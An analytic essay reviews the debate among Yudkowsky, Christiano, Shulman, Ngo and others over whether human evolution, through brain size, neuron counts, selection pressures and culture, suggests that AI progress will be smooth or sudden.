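In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that elephants should be very intelligent if extra brain tissue were enough. Their brains are three to four times as heavy as ours. A brain of a given size uses a much smaller share of an elephant's energy than of a human's, and an elephant's head already has room for it. He thought the large dinosaurs should have become intelligent this way even earlier. Since they didn't, he concluded that their brains lacked the algorithms that would have made extra tissue worthwhile.

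Neuron counts weaken this argument. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total of 86 billion. However, 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. The researchers suggest that the huge cerebellum serves the trunk, or perhaps communication by very low-pitched sound.

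Whales looked like a more serious problem, because earlier studies had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale. If the second figure were right, pilot whales would have over twice as many as humans. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half of a minke whale's brain, doubled the neuron count, and got 3.2 billion. Their formula predicts about 3 billion for pilot whales. They think the earlier studies sampled too little tissue. The one on minke whales had examined 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

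The new figures come from one elephant and one minke whale, but the gap with humans is far larger than normal variation between individuals. Nobody has yet used the new method on killer whales, pilot whales or other toothed whales, so the figures for those species are still predictions.

The choice to count only the cortex also needs defending. Before they had counted the elephant's neurons, Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues had proposed that ability depends on the neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. By that measure, the elephant would score three times as high as humans. One reason to leave out the cerebellum is that the elephant has 45 neurons there for each one in the cortex, while most mammals have about four. But the researchers settled on the cortex after seeing the result, so the elephant supports the theory less strongly than it would have if they had predicted the result.

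Neurons also differ between species. An elephant's cortical neurons, including their branches, are on average 10 to 40 times as large as those of other mammals studied, and each might do more work. Minke whale neurons may each do less work than giraffe neurons, because they have fewer branches and connection points.

The neuron counts do suggest why a bigger brain would not be worthwhile for an elephant. If the formulas hold for brains larger than any that exist, an elephant would need a brain of about 23 kg to match the human number of cortical neurons, and a whale would need one of nearly 50 kg. Elephants could in principle evolve smaller neurons instead. Christiano pointed out that birds have very small, low-energy neurons and do more with less energy than primates. Primates never evolved anything as good, so a species' lack of a useful design doesn't prove that evolution could not have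 produced it.

Shulman's explanation is that elephants and whales gain less from being clever. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, he tried to estimate how much less from the correlation between IQ and job performance in people, which is about 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, 0.4 for simpler jobs and 0.2 for repetitive manual work. He guessed that the equivalent for a killer whale or an elephant might be 0.1 or 0.05, because neither has hands and elephants live by grazing and browsing. Intelligence would then bring them 4 to 10 times less fitness than it brings humans.

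That explanation isn't quite enough. Elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people, and killer whales at least 60 times. Energy use rises more slowly than weight, roughly as its two-thirds or three-quarters power, so these animals use 12 to 22 times as much energy as a person. A brain that uses 20% of a human's energy would use only 1% to 2% of theirs. On Shulman's own numbers, the share of energy needed for such a brain falls by more than the benefit does. He told Yudkowsky that he had once had the same worry about large animals and still did not find the available explanations "fully satisfying". The explanations work better together, because a large animal with sparsely packed neurons gets less thinking for its energy and also benefits less from that thinking.

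Christiano also answered that elephants need big brains to run big bodies. This is true of the cerebellum at most, since the parts of the elephant's brain outside the cortex and cerebellum contain about 0.7 billion neurons, the same as in a human. He added that elephants might well have become highly intelligent within tens of millions of years, or perhaps 100 million, if primates hadn't done so first. If so, we can infer from the lack of highly intelligent elephants today only that their line was slower.

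### Hardware or algorithms

Shulman describes the dense packing of neurons in primates and birds as a "hardware" innovation. It is still an improvement in design, and without it a brain with as many cortical neurons as ours would have been enormous. But it evolved long before hominins, so human ancestors only had to keep it as their brains grew.

This leaves room for agreement with Yudkowsky, whose position had also become clearer. In 2013, he had favoured algorithms as the explanation, partly because AI had progressed more through software than hardware. He thought that an increase in brain size of only fourfold suggested the same pattern in hominins. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he said that about 95% of what let hominins get more from each brain connection than dinosaurs did should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He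 was less certain about what changed afterwards, but still expected many mutations affecting brain circuits.

Christiano thought the later difference came mainly from brain size, or from changes similar to those already under way in other primates. Chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals, so he found it natural to look for the source of human intelligence in something both species share. He also compared chimpanzees with what one would expect from differences in brain size among people.

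In the 2023 interview, Shulman put the standard deviation of human brain size at about 10% and the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.25. On these figures, doubling the brain would be a change of about eight standard deviations in size, and so about two in ability, or 30 IQ points. By the same arithmetic, shrinking a human brain to a third or a quarter of its size would lower ability by three to four standard deviations. Christiano estimated a drop of four, which corresponds to an IQ of 40. He thought this was in the right range for a chimpanzee, after allowing for some human adaptations to culture.

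Yudkowsky called the comparison "pretty blatantly false". He replied that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones, so nobody knows what a scaled-down human would be like. The calculation also extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the range in which anyone has measured it. It shows that the size explanation isn't absurd, but we can't use it to estimate how much of the gap size explains.

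Differences in ability among people are hard to explain by brain size alone. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice as large as average. Shulman accepts that brain size accounts for only a minority of the genetic influences on ability. He suggests that the rest may include harmful mutations, curiosity, and time spent learning, most of which would fit his comparison with AI training. He leans towards this view but says the evidence doesn't clearly establish it.

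Anatomy hasn't settled the question either. Yudkowsky argued that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex (most of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. But *A Brain for Speech* calls disproportionate growth contentious, and concludes from recent evidence that the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-order areas. Some reorganisation may simply result from a primate brain getting larger. Christiano made this point about AI too, where larger networks often need small design changes to work properly.

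### Genes that enlarge the cortex

A few genes found in humans but not in chimpanzees affect how many neurons the cortex produces. One of them, ARHGAP11B, arose about five million years ago when part of an older gene was copied. It causes certain stem cells in the developing cortex to multiply. In 2020, researchers added it to marmoset monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger, more folded cortex. The NOTCH2NL genes, which arose in a similar way, keep stem cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons.

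Another possible cause is a short stretch of protein called DUF1220, which human genes encode in many copies. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that additional copies were a major reason for the increase in neurons and brain size in monkeys, apes and especially humans. Because this hypothesis concerns a long trend among primates, it fits the idea that human evolution continued that trend.

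These genes suggest that a small number of mutations can enlarge the cortex considerably, which fits Yudkowsky's point that brain size alone could have changed quickly. But such mutations don't spread unless a larger brain raises fitness. If it didn't for most of that time, Shulman would also expect slow growth. The genes make it less likely that evolution was held up by the lack of a way to build a bigger cortex, but they don't show whether it was held up by the lack of better wiring or of a way of life in which intelligence raised fitness.

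### Cheap scale or new ideas

If Shulman is right, AI developers can get gains like those of human evolution by building larger models and training them for longer. The constraints that kept other animals' brains small do not apply to AI. Neural networks face no risk from predators while they learn, and companies pay directly for cognitive work. The sixfold increase in computing in the earlier example would also be modest by the industry's standards. Christiano put the increase in spending between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at about a hundredfold.

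This argument is compatible with a fast takeoff. In the 2021 exchange, Shulman expected broadly human-level AI to lead to an intelligence explosion in less than a year. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expected weaker systems to have large economic effects first, because gains from scale arrive step by step and each step can help fund the next.

If the human advantage came mainly from new algorithms, extra computing power may bring disappointing results until somebody has the right idea. Even after a long wait, that idea could lead to very sudden progress and a fast takeoff because, as Shulman told Patel, better software can run immediately on existing chips.

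The neuron counts fit a mixture of the two, with an early improvement in primate brains followed by a long period of growth. Cotra asked Yudkowsky why AI's equivalent of the early improvement should still be to come. It might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method of training them. In that case, the crucial idea is decades old and developers have been scaling it up ever since.

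Yudkowsky suggested that if systems like GPT stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, this would be evidence for a deeper difference between humans and the ancestors they share with chimpanzees. The two sides disagreed about what would count as a new architecture, since even GPT-3 included small changes to the design of GPT-2. Yudkowsky did not count these changes, but he did count the transformer, the design underlying both models. Christiano estimated that the transformer's predecessor, the LSTM, lagged behind it by only a factor of about three once engineers had given it similar small improvements. If that is right, developers could have compensated for not having the transformer by using about three times as much computing power.

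## The argument that evolution was not selecting for what makes humans powerful

Christiano doubts that the step from ape to human points to a sudden jump in AI, and his reason applies whether brain size or wiring made the difference. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that natural selection in apes did not favour the abilities that now make humans so powerful. Those abilities could therefore improve very quickly once selection happened to favour them. AI developers want useful machines from the start, so he expects the usefulness of AI to grow more steadily.

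Steady growth in this sense can still be very fast. Christiano predicted that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double, and doubling in four would mean growth of about 19% a year. He argues against a takeoff in which the most drastic changes come without a four-year doubling first.

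### What selection favoured in apes

A chimpanzee raises more offspring if it is good at finding food, holding its place in the group and avoiding injury. Being good at designing tools or adding to shared knowledge makes little difference. The two sets of abilities overlap, which is why evolution eventually produced humans. But Christiano thinks the overlap is small enough that some simple changes to a chimpanzee might make it much better at technology, science or accumulating culture.

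He gives two reasons why natural selection might not have made those changes. First, selection has no foresight, so a variant that would be very valuable in a hundred generations doesn't spread unless it also helps its bearers today. Second, selection acts on individuals, while knowledge benefits whole groups. Suppose a chimpanzee carries a variant that makes it teach others a better way to crack nuts. All 50 members of its group can then raise 2% more young, but the time spent teaching reduces the number the teacher raises by 3%. The group gains almost as many young as one average member raises. But the teacher raises fewer than its neighbours, so the variant becomes rarer.

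What selection favours can also change quickly. When a species or its surroundings change, a skill that had no effect on fitness may begin to matter, and it then starts improving fast. In Christiano's view, evolution is gradual only in the traits it is selecting for at the time, and other traits can change extremely rapidly. He says that features of technology that nobody is trying to improve also change abruptly all the time. Something similar often happens while developers train a single neural network, but he doesn't expect it across the field of AI, because developers as a group always care about usefulness.

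In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the example of a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, its sales jump overnight from almost nothing to millions of units. This can happen only if the company has ignored an obvious way to make money for years, and AI companies are unlikely to ignore a simple change that would make their product ten times better.

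### How far the human case can shift our view

Christiano adds that the prior probability of his explanation (how likely it was before anyone looked at the evidence) limits how much we can learn about intelligence from the human case. He states this in one sentence, but a short calculation shows how it works.

Suppose intelligence improves smoothly with effort, and let *p* be the probability that selection would still turn to these abilities late and produce a sudden rise in them. We would then see a jump like the human one with a probability of at least *p*. If intelligence instead comes in jumps, we would see one with a probability of at most 1. Observing a jump therefore multiplies the odds that intelligence comes in jumps by at most 1/*p*. The table shows the effect on someone who starts out 20% confident that it does.

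| Prior probability of Christiano's explanation (*p*) | Greatest possible increase in the odds | Highest confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 33% |
| 10% | 10 times | 71% |
| 1% | 100 times | 96% |

So the limit matters a great deal if *p* is a half and hardly at all if it is 1%. Yudkowsky answered that theories often start with low prior probabilities when they explain away the few awkward facts we have. That is a fair warning about explanations invented after the fact, but long before anyone argued about AI, biologists had established that selection is short-sighted and acts mainly on individuals. It is uncertain whether a late change in selection would produce a jump as large as the human one. A value of *p* well above 1% seems reasonable, and in that case the human example can't make anyone nearly certain of a jump in AI unless they were already close to certain.

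### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then debated it live. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains his fullest answer.

His main point does not depend on selection having favoured science. Hominins left more offspring if they could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other. The same kind of brain could later design nuclear power plants, which takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that those hominins had never needed. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes to an animal whose existing genes were useful for something else. If a modest addition to an ape opened up so many fields at once, there are designs for minds in which a small change brings a very wide gain. They exist whatever selection favoured, and AI developers could come across one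 too.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeat the point in the online supplement to their 2025 book, under the heading *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can go miles below the surface. Humans have built machines that fly faster and dive deeper, although selection never favoured either ability in human ancestors. The supplement adds that generality comes in degrees and that nobody has a formal theory of it.

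This is good evidence that such designs exist, but much weaker evidence about how suddenly a developer would reach one. People with the brains that made handaxes did not design power plants straight away, and Yudkowsky grants that they first needed new ways of thinking that required no change to the brain. If some of the gain came from those new ways of thinking, that part is not evidence about what a few extra genes can do.

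*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* (2018), an earlier reply to Christiano, tries to show that a jump is likely because such designs exist. It pictures all possible minds as a landscape in which height stands for ability. Evolution can only take small steps from one generation to the next, so if ability rose abruptly, the landscape must contain cliffs. AI developers can change many things at once, so they would be more likely than evolution to meet a cliff. But one reader replied that evolution may have moved across this landscape for hundreds of millions of years before selection began to favour greater ability. Ability could then have risen steadily over a few million years, which would look sudden in geological time even without a cliff.

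The fossils fit the steady slope at least as well, because brain volume passed through many intermediate values. Alexander notes that the intermediate species also had some human abilities but not others. *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and spread across much of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. He also presents the best case for a jump. By his account, the number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase changed the world. The contrast is sharper for the cortex, where humans have less than three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. But Christiano's explanation covers this too. Evolution selected rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees for life as monkeys and apes, and the contrast looks much smaller if we compare how well each species does what it was selected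 to do.

Yudkowsky's other complaint is that Christiano has not met the burden of proof. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* tried to infer from human evolution a curve for how ability depends on effort, and Yudkowsky says Christiano offers no alternative curve. In Yudkowsky's account, Christiano points out that AI development will differ from evolution and then goes back to assuming that progress is smooth. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance.

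Yudkowsky also denies that a slightly worse version of an invention usually has a slightly smaller effect. He argues that no company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and reached 10% of its value, and that no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design, but they do not have spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano prefers examples such as chess programs, which improved gradually for decades. Each side can find examples that suit it, a problem Yudkowsky had already raised with Hanson. Alexander came to think that the comparison with chimpanzees should carry little weight, and noted that Yudkowsky kept using it while recommending that people reason about AI without analogies.

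### Where the two agree

Yudkowsky concedes that neither apes nor humans were selected for generality, so the path to general intelligence should look at least somewhat different when developers pursue it deliberately. Christiano had argued that designers would give up speed or accept higher costs to make an AI general as early as possible, so the first general systems would be weaker than people. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true". The article *general intelligence* similarly argues that a mind might lack the special abilities humans evolved for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, and still be far more general than a chimpanzee.

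In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky grants that GPT-3 is some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. The model had picked up shallow patterns across a very wide range of subjects without first acquiring anything like the depth of an ape's mind, a combination that evolution never produced.

He denies that early generality would give the world years of warning. Somebody could give the first general system a hundred times as much computing power, and Christiano's essay does not show that the system would then take five years to become dangerous. An ape that had just become slightly more general had no comparable way to grow.

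In the live debate, Christiano restated his case in terms of money, saying that something is easier to improve when people have spent little on it. He would try to explain the sudden progress of DeepMind's Go programs partly by the change from single programmers to a large, well-funded team. The equivalent in evolution is selection starting to favor a trait it had not favored before. He expected that by the time AI becomes really powerful, the industry producing it would have invested trillions of dollars and have few cheap improvements left.

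This version of the argument is easier to test, and Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected coding assistants to start out poor, gradually improve, and speed up programming a great deal before any drastic takeoff. He thought OpenAI's Codex, the newest one at the time, was not yet useful. By late 2026, after several years in which such tools were partly useful, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. This matches Christiano's prediction, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view, because he had agreed that systems able to write simple games would come before systems able to improve themselves explosively.

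### Ngo's two questions

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's argument more systematically in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He thinks chimpanzees already have good general cognitive skills, such as memory and abstraction, and good social skills, such as recognising faces and reading emotions. What they seriously lack is cultural skills, meaning language, imitation and teaching. Even parrots, which can form words, have nothing like a simple language. Ngo therefore concentrates on culture and asks two questions:

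- Are there simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals that would make them much better at accumulating culture? He puts the probability at 50%.
- Will humans continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to their AIs? He puts this at 30%.

Christiano's argument holds only if there were simple changes for selection to overlook and AI developers are unlikely to overlook similar ones. If there were no such changes, the human jump came from the nature of intelligence or culture. If there were, but AI developers are likely to overlook similar ones, AI could jump for the same reason humans did.

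To answer the first question, Ngo considers why no other animal has cultural skills close to ours. He gives each of three explanations a probability of being the most important, and stresses that the numbers are very rough.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful until other skills are near the human level | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly |
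| It would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Developers who do favour it may avoid a jump |
| It is too complex to acquire until other skills are near the human level | 15% | Some abilities may appear quickly once others are in place |

Most animals might gain little from culture because they copy each other too inaccurately for knowledge to build up, or because their groups are too small. If so, even a far-sighted breeder would see little benefit until late in the process, when the benefit would become large.

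Christiano's explanation is the one in the middle row. Language takes at least two individuals, so the first animal to have a little of it gains nothing. Listeners also risk being deceived, and speakers risk getting nothing in return. Ngo has doubts about this, because many kinds of altruism have overcome the same obstacles by starting among relatives, whose shared genes make helping worthwhile. If simple culture would have helped chimpanzees even more than the other forms of altruism they could evolve, it is odd that they didn't evolve it. He still gives this explanation the highest probability, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection, which is only about a hundred generations.

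The possibility that culture is too complex is the hardest to judge. Children learn language very easily, and this might depend on general skills that took a long time to evolve, or grammar might largely reflect patterns of thought that apes already had.

### Could AI developers miss something simple?

Ngo is more doubtful about his second question. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in *Perceptrons*. He also suspects that nobody would have predicted how valuable cultural learning would be to chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. Developers have humans to imitate, but still understand little about how human intelligence works.

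Christiano could reply that overlooked ideas rarely cause sudden jumps in other technologies. Ngo thinks AI may be an exception, because an automatic training process does most of the design work and people contribute only at a high level.

Growth in computing power may make jumps larger. If new ideas and computing power can replace each other, a steady supply of computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. But if ideas multiply the value of computing power, an idea that comes ten years late causes a larger jump, because there is much more computing power for it to use. Ngo was unsure which is true, but leaned towards the second for modern AI.

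Developers also don't understand the details of what training produces, so they may fail to notice that something important is missing. They may also know what they want but be unable to specify it. A company might train an AI on difficult tasks that are easy to score, and hope that the skills carry over to other work. The company would then resemble natural selection, which favoured skills like making handaxes and produced the ability to do physics as a side effect.

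One point in Christiano's favour is that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so a system that is bad at part of a job may still be valuable for the rest. An animal in the wild has to be competent at everything it needs to survive. A missing ability therefore hides the value of other abilities less in AI than in nature.

The idea that the field has overlooked something simple still has support. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core which nobody has yet discovered, that the human brain proves this core exists, and that an AI built on it would need surprisingly little computing power to train. If that is right, the answer to Ngo's second question is no.

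If the two questions are independent, Ngo's figures give only a 15% chance that both answers are yes. One reader asked why, in that case, he had moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo replied that this was an argument about an argument about an argument, and that at each level he became less confident that it still addressed the right thing. He also acknowledged that the questions are not independent. His figures allow anything from 0% to 30%, depending on how the answers are correlated. Even if Christiano's reply fails completely, the human case is still only one piece of evidence for a jump.

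### What is selected, or how well

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument. Ngo treats evolution as a poor designer that missed something valuable, and asks whether human designers are good enough to do better. Shah replied that the argument depends on what is being selected for, not on the designer's skill. Evolution was selecting for reproductive success, and a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours might not have had more young. Shah would expect AI developers to make steady progress even if they were as crude as evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by how useful they were.

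He compares this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to understand relativity. After years of physics, the student learns algebra much faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's progress would show a sudden leap in algebra but not in physics. It would be odd to call the late start in algebra an oversight, since the student hadn't been trying to learn it before.

Ngo answered that culture did eventually become very good for fitness, so he thought that saying evolution was not selecting for culture and saying it was selecting for fitness badly were two descriptions of the same thing. Shah agreed that the second description isn't wrong but found it useless for prediction, partly because humans plan ahead so much better than evolution does.

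Shah is right about what Christiano's argument says, but Ngo's doubts still apply to whether developers really select for usefulness. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* had already argued that they don't, because nobody has a measure of intelligence to improve directly and researchers have relied on many narrow substitutes. Ngo's worry about companies that train on easily scored tasks is the same objection. But customers pay for results, not test scores, so a company whose products do well only on tests has a strong reason to notice. Although this pressure towards usefulness is indirect, it is much more direct than anything that pushed apes towards science.

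### Breeding monkeys for civilization

Ngo proposed a thought experiment that clarifies the disagreement. Someone breeds monkeys by always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization, and continues until the monkeys build one. The question is whether their progress would be much smoother than that of human ancestors, or about the same. Ngo starts with monkeys because chimpanzees' abilities may already be so unbalanced that a jump is hard to avoid.

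The breeder cannot begin by rewarding technology, because monkeys don't have any. Shah expected much smoother progress, provided the breeder could reward earlier signs, such as intelligence or simple forms of culture, and Ngo thought Christiano would too. Ngo himself leaned slightly towards a path like the human one.

A model with invented numbers shows why they could disagree. Let a group's technology equal individual cleverness multiplied by cultural skill, with both starting at 1. Natural selection raises cleverness to 10 over the first 90 periods while cultural skill stays at 1, then raises cultural skill to 10 over the next 10 periods. The breeder applies the same total selection but spreads it evenly over time, so both traits rise together and reach 10 after 100 periods. The last column adds a threshold at a cultural skill of 5, below which culture contributes nothing because the monkeys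 lose knowledge as fast as they discover it.

| Period | Natural selection | Breeder, no threshold | Breeder, with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 83 | 83 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Breeding removes the jump entirely if there is no threshold, as Christiano would predict. If there is one, the jump still happens, but much earlier, in monkeys only half as clever. Yudkowsky's position is closest to the second case. He agrees that generality would come sooner if someone selected for it, but he expects it to bring many new abilities at once whenever it comes. The thought experiment doesn't settle whether there is a threshold. For culture, that depends largely on how accurately animals copy each other.

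In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano also calls breeding a better analogy for training AI than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape the process. He was discussing whether an AI would share its makers' goals, but the reason applies equally to its abilities.

### Smooth progress and hard progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly debate whether progress will be smooth, which is a separate question from whether it gets harder. Progress is smooth if a little more effort always brings a little more ability, and it gets harder if each equal increase in effort adds less ability than the last. Progress can be smooth, get harder, do both, or do neither.

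| | Gains do not get harder | Gains get harder |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Steady acceleration | Gradual levelling off |
| **In jumps** | Leaps in quick succession | Leaps with longer and longer waits between them |

Christiano belongs in the top left. In the 2021 debate, he described AI that doubles the speed of the whole field of AI research, doubles it again after perhaps six months, and again after another three. He objected only to the idea that this process would begin abruptly. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as productive as they are, so the first doubling of its impact after that point would take something like a year, not weeks. Ngo observed that this is much faster than any mainstream forecast, and thought it more useful to compare both men with Hanson than with each other. By Alexander's account, Christiano gave a sudden takeoff a probability of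 about one in three.

Yudkowsky's position also now depends less on jumps in the underlying design. The supplement to the 2025 book says in *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?* that there is a smooth path from brains like a chimpanzee's to brains like ours, and that someone who saw only the brains could hardly tell which would lead to a society that walks on the Moon. *If Anyone Builds It* calls this a threshold effect, in which a quantity changes gradually but its consequences do not. It says that nobody knows which change mattered in humans, and that the same threshold may not exist for AI, which has had some knowledge of language and science from the start. It also says that the book's case for danger does not depend on a fast takeoff. On this account, Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right about the brain and still disagree about what people would see happening around them.

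As with returns, the answer depends on the scale of measurement. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but the same rate of improvement changes everything when it goes from 66 to 200.

If Christiano is right that selection began to favour human abilities only recently, then evolution produced them with much less cumulative selection than the age of animal brains suggests. His explanation of the jump therefore also gives some reason to think that raising a mind from the ape level to the human level is not very hard, provided that selection was not exceptionally strong while it lasted.

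But his remark about money limits what we can conclude from this. The first improvements to a neglected trait are usually the easiest. If culture and technology were neglected in apes, hominins could have progressed quickly by making the easy improvements, and later ones could still be much harder. The speed of their progress would then be evidence of how much selection had left undone in apes, but little evidence of how much effort it takes to improve a mind that people have already spent years trying to make useful.

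## The argument that the human advantage is mostly culture

Ngo and Christiano discussed culture as a trait that selection may have neglected in apes. Other writers go further and attribute most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Human brains reached roughly their present size long before anyone farmed, wrote or smelted metal. If most human power comes from knowledge accumulated since then, the difference in ability between a chimpanzee and a rocket engineer is a poor guide to what a better brain can do by itself.

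### Vinding's zero-to-one differences

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) disputes the common idea that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. He notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and apparently beat them at some video games. In his summary of the research, individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in that they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate much more within their own group.

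Over thousands of years, these traits led to symbolic language that can express science, and to technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls both "zero-to-one" differences, which can't be repeated. Chimpanzees have no physics, while people can predict the motion of the planets so accurately that an AI could improve the predictions only slightly. An AI could also harvest more energy than people do, but people have already gone from harvesting none to hundreds of quintillions of joules a year.

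Vinding places these leaps between early humans and people today, long after the split from chimpanzees. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics if anyone had been able to teach them. He therefore thinks people who attribute the human advantage to better brains will expect too much from one improved machine, and he considers a sudden takeoff by a single AI system unlikely.

Most of the growth in human power came after the step from nothing to something, which can happen only once. The Romans already had writing, mathematics and technology that improved over generations, so in Vinding's terms, all the change between Rome and the Moon landing was merely quantitative. An AI could bring about another change of that size without a new step from nothing to something.

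Vinding also argues that human abilities cover a wide range, and that the best human chess players are fairly close to the limit. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, a beginner has a rating of about 300, the human record is 2,882, and estimates for the best possible machine are around 3,600. Computers took more than four decades and a millionfold increase in computing power to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion. But chess probably has a ceiling because two perfect players would draw, and Vinding agrees that it is only one limited game. Nobody has found a similar ceiling just above the best human scientists.

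### Pope's lost knowledge

Some writers expect a "sharp left turn" in AI, a sudden jump in ability like the one they see in human history. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, traces the human jump to a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have.

In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits only its genes, slightly changed. Humans also pass on some of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution updates the genes once. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Progress would then surge as soon as knowledge began to pass between generations, even if brains had been improving smoothly.

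To recreate this bottleneck, AI developers would have to let each model learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. In practice they use most of their computing power for one large training run, which they plan using smaller models. They do train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes little because each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If each used ten times as much, for instance, perfectly reusing the computing power from every earlier model would add only about 11% to the newest one's total.

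AI systems do lose knowledge in another way. What a model works out during a task is normally lost unless somebody stores it. But developers can add records of that work to the next model's training data, and they use far less than a billion times as much computing power to run a model as to train it.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects either to cause a smaller relative jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly unlock a process thousands of times faster than the previous one. In his view, evolution gives us no reason to expect a surge in AI, because AI training lacks what caused the human surge.

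This conclusion holds for the surge but not for the rest of the evolutionary evidence, and it leaves open how much selection it took to produce a brain capable of culture. Pope's figure of 100,000 is very uncertain because it treats one update in a brain as equal to a generation of genetic change. At that rate, one generation of culture would achieve as much as two million years of evolution, yet people lived for thousands of generations before they farmed. Either far less than one part in 10,000 survived during most of that time, or each update in a brain achieves much less than Pope assumes.

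### One-time gains

Yudkowsky worked through a similar argument in 2013, that if accumulating knowledge is a threshold humans have already crossed, an AI can't benefit from crossing it again. One reply is that communication is useless without intelligence. Even if a device could transfer skills directly between chimpanzees' brains, the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. But no single human brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use either, so much of the human gain may still have come from sharing knowledge.

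Yudkowsky then suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, but AI systems might transfer complete skills to each other, like thousands of copies of Einstein who could read each other's thoughts.

A defender of one-time gains can answer that the first 1% might matter most. Suppose *N* thinkers each share a fraction *c* of their work, so that each can draw on the work of 1 + *c*(*N* − 1) thinkers, counting their own. This formula reproduces a case Yudkowsky describes.

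| Number of thinkers | Sharing nothing | Sharing 1% | Sharing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | About 11 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1 | About 1 million | 100 million |

A thousand thinkers who share 1% do better than 100 million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything do far worse than 100 million who share 1%. For the larger group, sharing the first 1% multiplies the total by a million, and sharing the rest multiplies it by another hundred. That last increase would still be enormous, so even under this model AI could gain a great deal by sharing more.

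Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing if the main threshold was already in the past.

Generality could be another threshold. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees can't represent at all, such as the number 37. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a theorem states that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is no further generality to gain. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument about communication. Some people probably can't understand linear algebra. With unlimited time and paper, such a person could simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Humans therefore don't seem to have reached the limit of generality.

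In a sense every improvement is a one-time gain, since an invention such as the steam engine can be made only once. Yudkowsky readily accepts that hominins crossed important thresholds. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% past one of them, and he is extremely sceptical that no more thresholds lie ahead. He concedes that growth records alone can hardly confirm or refute one-time gains.

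### Toddlers compared with apes

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is about individual minds. It holds that humans evolved special skills for learning from others and taking part in a culture, and that most other human abilities develop from these skills during childhood. The rival view is that a larger brain made humans better at everything.

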